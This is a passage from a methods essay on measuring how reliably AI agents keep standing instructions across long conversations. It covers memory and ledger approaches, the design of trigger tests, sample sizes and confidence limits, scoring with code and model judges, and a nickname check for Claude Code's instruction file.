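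The two papers report opposite effects from ordinary memory systems. In Zhao and Wu's tests, all six systems lowered DeepSeek's score, to between 46.5% and 58.3%. In the tests by Bei and colleagues, plain retrieval raised Sonnet's score from 52.2% to 66.2%. The tests used different models, and the agents without a memory system may also have seen different amounts of the conversation. In both papers, though, the researchers' own records worked better than retrieval alone.

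PM-Bench contains no "whenever" rules, so it gives little evidence about the "recurring" label. The design looks right for standing instructions, but it still needs to be tested on them.

Checking records before every action also takes time. Khan and Lipizzi tested a check that stopped an agent from repeating actions, with a fixed amount of time for memory on each turn. With the memory store inside the same program, the agent repeated none of 12 actions. When each lookup took an extra 110 milliseconds, there was no time for lookups, and the agent repeated 7.2 actions on average. The delay would hardly matter for a chat assistant that checks once per message, but an agent that takes many quick actions might skip checks to save time.

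### Asking the agent to check itself

A simpler approach is to have the agent keep its own list or to prompt it at intervals. Liu and Gabriel tested both on PM-Bench. The to-do ledger was a list of pending tasks, their expected cues and their status, which the agent updated at every step. The "heartbeat" periodically prompted the agent to consider checking the clock, messages and other sources. In one setup the agent could switch the heartbeat on or off, and in two others the software forced it to run. The table gives averages for eight models, except for false positives, which are totals.

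| Setup | F1 (%) | False positives | Tasks from an earlier day completed (%) | Changed tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra support | 60.0 | 199 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8 | 134 | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1 | 178 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Forced heartbeat, every 60 minutes | 56.6 | 422 | 32.1 | 44.4 |
| Forced heartbeat, every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 489 | 35.7 | 47.2 |

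The forced 30-minute heartbeat helped agents with changed tasks and tasks that required checking the clock, but it more than doubled the number of wrong actions, to about 61 per agent over the week. Prompting agents to look for something to do seems to make them act even when nothing is due.

The optional heartbeat has the best average, but one model accounts for most of its advantage. Qwen3-8B rose from 42.0% to 71.9% with the heartbeat. Without that model, the average rises only from 62.6% to 64.1%, and the to-do ledger does slightly better, at 65.0%. Each model ran the week once per setup, so a 30-point gain in one small model is weak evidence for the method.

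No method helped every model. The ledger raised the score for six of the eight models but lowered it by 8.6 points for Mistral Large, and GPT-5.3-Codex did best with no extra support. More checking by more agents didn't help. A team of agents with a coordinator made 1,661 queries across the eight runs, compared with 106 for single agents without support, and averaged 45.2%.

The ledger is more relevant to the sneeze rule than the heartbeat is. A heartbeat mainly helps an agent find triggers in places it has to check, but a sneeze is already in the user's message. A ledger puts a fresh copy of the rule near the end of the conversation at every step, where the model can compare it with the user's latest message. The ledger would need to list the sneeze rule as permanently open, because an agent that marked it complete after responding to the first sneeze would miss the next one.

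## How should such a test be built and its score read?

An agent that answers all nine triggers in a standard run of GoodAI's test gets a perfect score, but its true compliance rate could still be only 66%. A better test needs many more trials. It also has to vary distance and repetition separately, which the original test doesn't do.

### Separating distance from repetition

The simplest fix is to place some first triggers late in the conversation and some third triggers early. In the plan below, every conversation is 100,000 tokens long when the scored trigger appears.

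| Scored trigger | Tokens before the rule | Tokens from rule to scored trigger | Earlier triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, early | 98,000 | 2,000 | None |
| First, late | 0 | 100,000 | None |
| Third, early | 98,000 | 2,000 | Two, after the rule |
| Third, late, with old answers | 0 | 100,000 | Two, within 2,000 tokens of the rule |
| Third, late, with recent answers | 0 | 100,000 | Two, in the last 2,000 tokens |

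The early and late first triggers differ only in their distance from the rule. The early first and early third triggers differ only in how many times the trigger has already appeared. Putting filler before the rule keeps the total length equal, so the effect of distance isn't confused with the effect of a longer conversation. The last two rows test whether recent correct answers help more than old ones, as they should if the agent is copying them.

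Distance and repetition may also worsen each other's effects. Suppose an agent answers 98% of first triggers early in a conversation and 90% late in it. For third triggers, it answers 97% early and 75% late, when its previous answers are old. Distance then lowers the rate by 8 points for first triggers and 22 points for third triggers. A test with only early first triggers and late third triggers would show a drop from 98% to 75%, but couldn't separate the effects of distance and repetition.

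Crossing these five arrangements with three kinds of distractor (trivia, varied conversation and hard problems) gives 15 conditions. Adding a second request to half of the triggering messages doubles that to 30. A researcher with a small budget could run all five arrangements with trivia, then try the other distractors only in the arrangement where the first trigger comes late.

A tester can also copy a conversation and end each copy differently. One copy could end with a sneeze, another with a remark about someone else's sneeze, and a third with a question about the rule. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues already keep a log that can restore an interrupted run, which is most of what this requires. If the agent has a memory system, the tester would also have to copy its stored memories.

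### Controls

One control presents the same triggers without the rule, in case a scenario's required response is close to what the model would say anyway. The useful figure is then the difference between how often the model gives the required response with the rule and without it.

This control needs more than the five attempts per scenario that Zhang and colleagues made. A trigger that produces the reminder by itself 20% of the time would still pass their filter about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

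Near misses show whether the agent responds too readily. Useful ones repeat the trigger's wording without meeting the condition, as in "My sister just went 'Achooo!' in the middle of her speech" or "How would you translate 'Achooo!' into French?" Two people should label each near miss before the run, and the tester should drop any they label differently. The compliance rate and the false-alarm rate on the remaining near misses are used to calculate d′, which measures how well the agent tells triggers from near misses.

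After the ordinary triggers, the user should withdraw the rule, then sneeze again soon afterwards and much later. The later sneeze is an especially good test of a memory system, because a search for text like "Achooo!" will probably find the original rule but may miss "You can stop offering tissues now".

A final question about the rule helps explain a miss. The tester should ask it in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking it in the original would remind the agent of the rule before any later trigger.

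| Reply to the sneeze | Answer about the rule | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Correct | The agent kept the rule and applied it |
| Tissue | Wrong | The agent copied its earlier answers |
| No tissue | Correct | The agent could recover the rule but did not act on it |
| No tissue | Wrong | The agent had lost the rule |

The third row is ambiguous for a memory system. The system may retrieve the rule in response to the question but not the sneeze, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the rule was in the model's context when it missed the trigger.

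### Recording every presentation

A score of 0.67 doesn't show which trigger the agent missed, so the results should list every outcome in order, with each trigger's actual distance from the rule and whether the rule was still in the model's input. The full text of each reply is also worth keeping, since "Bless you!" and a list of trivia answers suggest different problems.

An average score can also be less certain than it looks. To estimate how much a total score might vary, Castillo-Bolado and colleagues picked one of the three results for each task at random, added them up, and repeated this 1,000 times. A task adds no variation if the agent gets the same score on all three tests. Nine correct answers out of nine therefore make success look certain, although the researchers call three repetitions "not very reliable".

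### How many trials are enough?

If an agent answers each trigger correctly with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of nine successes in a row is *p*⁹. The lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

*p* = 0.025^(1/9) ≈ 0.66.

The one-sided version uses 5% instead. It suits a tester who only wants to show that an agent is at least as reliable as some standard. This table gives the lowest compliance rate consistent with a perfect score:

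| Triggers, all answered | Two-sided 95% limit | One-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| 30 | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| 300 | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 368 by the stricter two-sided standard. If there is one failure, the one-sided standard requires about 473 trials.

Even a low failure rate adds up over a long conversation. An agent that answers 95% of triggers has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of answering twenty in a row. To have a 95% chance of answering all twenty, it would need to answer 99.7% of triggers, and demonstrating that rate would take nearly 1,200 trials without a miss.

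Comparing two conditions can also take hundreds of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 95% and 90% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 430 conversations per condition. About 50 per condition are enough to detect a difference between 95% and 75%. Testing whether distance matters more after repeated triggers takes roughly twice as many conversations per condition as testing for a simple difference of the same size.

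Matched conversations make better use of each trial. Mittal tested the same 90 instructions with and without added work, then applied McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changed. Suppose that in 300 matched pairs, the agent obeys the early trigger but misses the late one in 20 and does the opposite in 6. The test statistic is (|20 − 6| − 1)² / (20 + 6) = 6.5, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large only about 1% of the time.

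### Why triggers in one conversation count for less

All these calculations assume independent trials, but triggers in the same conversation share a rule, a history and often the agent's earlier answers, so the agent tends to pass or fail them together.

The MemGPT results are an extreme case of triggers in the same test not being independent. At the longer spans, MemGPT answered two-thirds of its 36 triggers, missing all three in four tests and answering all three in the other eight. If each trigger had been independent, about 30% of the tests would have been perfect, and most would have had one or two misses. Because the three results in each test were always the same, the 36 triggers count as at most 12 independent trials.

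A common correction divides the number of triggers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of triggers per conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With three triggers per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, 300 triggers count as 150 independent ones. A tester can avoid this correlation by scoring one trigger per conversation, or account for it by treating each conversation as a single unit in the analysis.

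Tests in the same conversation may not be independent. In the quote task, Castillo-Bolado and colleagues found that the first repetition strongly influenced the overall result. A standard run puts all nine triggers in one conversation, so it may be closer to one independent trial than to nine.

Dependence between responses also changes the odds of a long run without a miss. Suppose an agent never misses in half of its conversations and answers 90% of triggers in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but its chance of answering twenty in a row is 56%, compared with 36% if responses were independent. If compliance falls with each repetition, the chance could instead be much lower than 36%. A reliable estimate of how often an agent answers twenty triggers in a row therefore requires conversations with twenty triggers.

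The choice of rules also limits the conclusions. Three hundred conversations testing a rule about sneezing give a precise result for that rule only. Even if an agent followed the rules in all seven of GoodAI's scenarios perfectly, and those rules were a random sample of similar ones, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the share of such rules it would follow perfectly would extend down to 59%.

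Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times on the same 260 TriggerBench tasks and got overall scores of 59.6%, 60.4% and 61.5%. The standard deviation across runs is one point, so the model's overall score is stable on those tasks. That figure doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing those tasks over others, which has a standard deviation of about three points for a random sample of 260 tasks with a success rate near 60%.

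### Scoring the replies

A short program can score the sneeze test by converting the reply to lower case, removing punctuation and looking for the six required words in a row. It accepts "Bless you! Here is a tissue for you" and rejects "Here is a problem for you", even though the second reply scores high on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. Mittal's checkers work similarly. A strict checker examines the raw reply, and a looser one passes the reply if any of eight cleaned-up versions satisfies the instruction.

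The code would still make some mistakes, such as accepting a question that only quotes the required sentence and rejecting "Here's a tissue for you". The tester should decide in advance whether a contraction counts, then read every reply that contains only part of the required sentence and a random sample of the rest.

If a rule doesn't specify exact words, a person or another language model has to judge the reply. The two researchers who checked TriggerBench's judge agreed with each other on 97.1% of the sampled replies, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.94. Kappa is

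*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 52% here. GPT-4o's agreement with each of them, at 94% and 93%, gives kappas of 0.88 and 0.86.

That is good agreement, though the two people had used the judge's instructions as their guide and had discussed the criteria first. It shows that GPT-4o applied the researchers' definition well, but ordinary users might use a different definition.

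A judge that misclassifies 6% of compliant replies and 6% of noncompliant ones can compare agents that differ by 20 percentage points, but it can't establish that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. With this judge, an agent that complies 99% of the time will appear to comply only 93% of the time. Running more trials would measure the 93% more precisely but wouldn't correct the error.

The researchers manually corrected scoring errors in the LTM Benchmark, all in other tasks. In the joke task, the GPT-4 turbo judge gave credit to an agent that referred to a different joke. In a restaurant role-play, the scoring system sometimes treated a question about a dish as an order and ended the test early, so the researchers had to use the agent's other attempts to estimate how it would have done. They kept the automatic scores alongside the corrected ones, which lets other researchers review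 the changes.

### Does the score predict ordinary use?

GoodAI's test opens by announcing that it is a memory test. A tester can measure the effect of this announcement by running the same conversations with and without it. Both versions should keep the request for very short answers, because removing that too could also change the results. Even without the announcement, a model may recognise the test from the strange rule and the long run of trivia, so some conversations should look like ordinary use throughout.

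Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that behaviour in real use depends on the model, the surrounding software and prompts, and the setting. A test of the model alone therefore can't distinguish two products that use the same model in different ways. In an experiment with three leading models and 180 transcripts, they added a prompt that told models to help users check their answers. One model reached the top score for doing so, while another didn't change.

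GoodAI's memory system likewise helped Llama 3 70B far more than it helped Claude 3 Opus. A trigger score therefore applies only to the combination of model, memory system and prompt tested. A company that changes its memory system should run the test again, even if it keeps the same model.

It's also uncertain whether an agent that keeps an arbitrary rule will keep a useful one. Unlike the tissue rule, "Whenever I mention a price, convert it to euros" requires the agent to recognise prices in many forms and do a calculation. Two intermediate rules would separate these difficulties. One could ask for a fixed phrase whenever the user mentions a price, and the other could ask the agent to convert the last price to euros whenever the user types "Achooo!" If agents did well on the second but badly on the first, the problem would be recognising the trigger.

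The original task may now be too easy to separate good agents from each other. Even with models from 2024, it was one of only two tasks in the LTM Benchmark that any agent reliably mastered at every span. The other was a simple question about favourite colours. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues planned to drop tasks once they became trivial. The task would be harder with several rules at once, triggers that share no words with the rule, or a second request in the same message.

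The easy version is still worth keeping. An agent that fails it will probably fail harder rules too, and a 1% failure rate matters to someone who relies on a rule hundreds of times. Tests that use an arbitrary phrase cost little to run, code can score them almost perfectly, and a model is very unlikely to produce the phrase by accident. A tester can also invent new triggers and responses for each run, so a model can't do well just because the published scenarios were in its training data. These advantages make it practical to run the hundreds of trials that a claim of high reliability requires.

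### Odd phrases as a check in practice

Some programmers already use a similar check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Sheminsky (2026) recommends adding a line that tells the agent to always address the user by a particular nickname. When the nickname disappears from its replies, Sheminsky concludes that the agent has lost the instructions in the file.

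The check takes almost no effort, and a missing nickname is easy to notice, but a missing nickname doesn't prove that the file is gone. Anthropic's *debug your config*, a page of documentation for Claude Code, distinguishes between a file that has failed to load and an instruction the agent isn't following. The agent follows instructions less reliably when they are vague, when two files conflict, or when a file is long. A user who notices a missing nickname can run /context, a command described on the page, to see whether the file has loaded.

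A missing nickname is weaker evidence that the file is missing if the agent often drops the nickname for other reasons. Suppose the file is missing for 5% of replies, and the agent never uses the nickname in those replies. If it also forgets the nickname in 5% of the remaining replies, the file will have been present for nearly half of the replies that lack the nickname.

Continued use of the nickname can also mislead the user. The nickname appears in every earlier reply, so the agent may keep copying it after the instruction is gone. The agent may also follow that one line while ignoring others. A triggered phrase that the agent hasn't yet used would be a better check. For example, the file could say, "Whenever I type 'lantern', reply 'The harbour is closed'." The agent couldn't copy its first correct reply from an earlier one, but it could copy that reply later, so the user would need a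 new phrase for each check.
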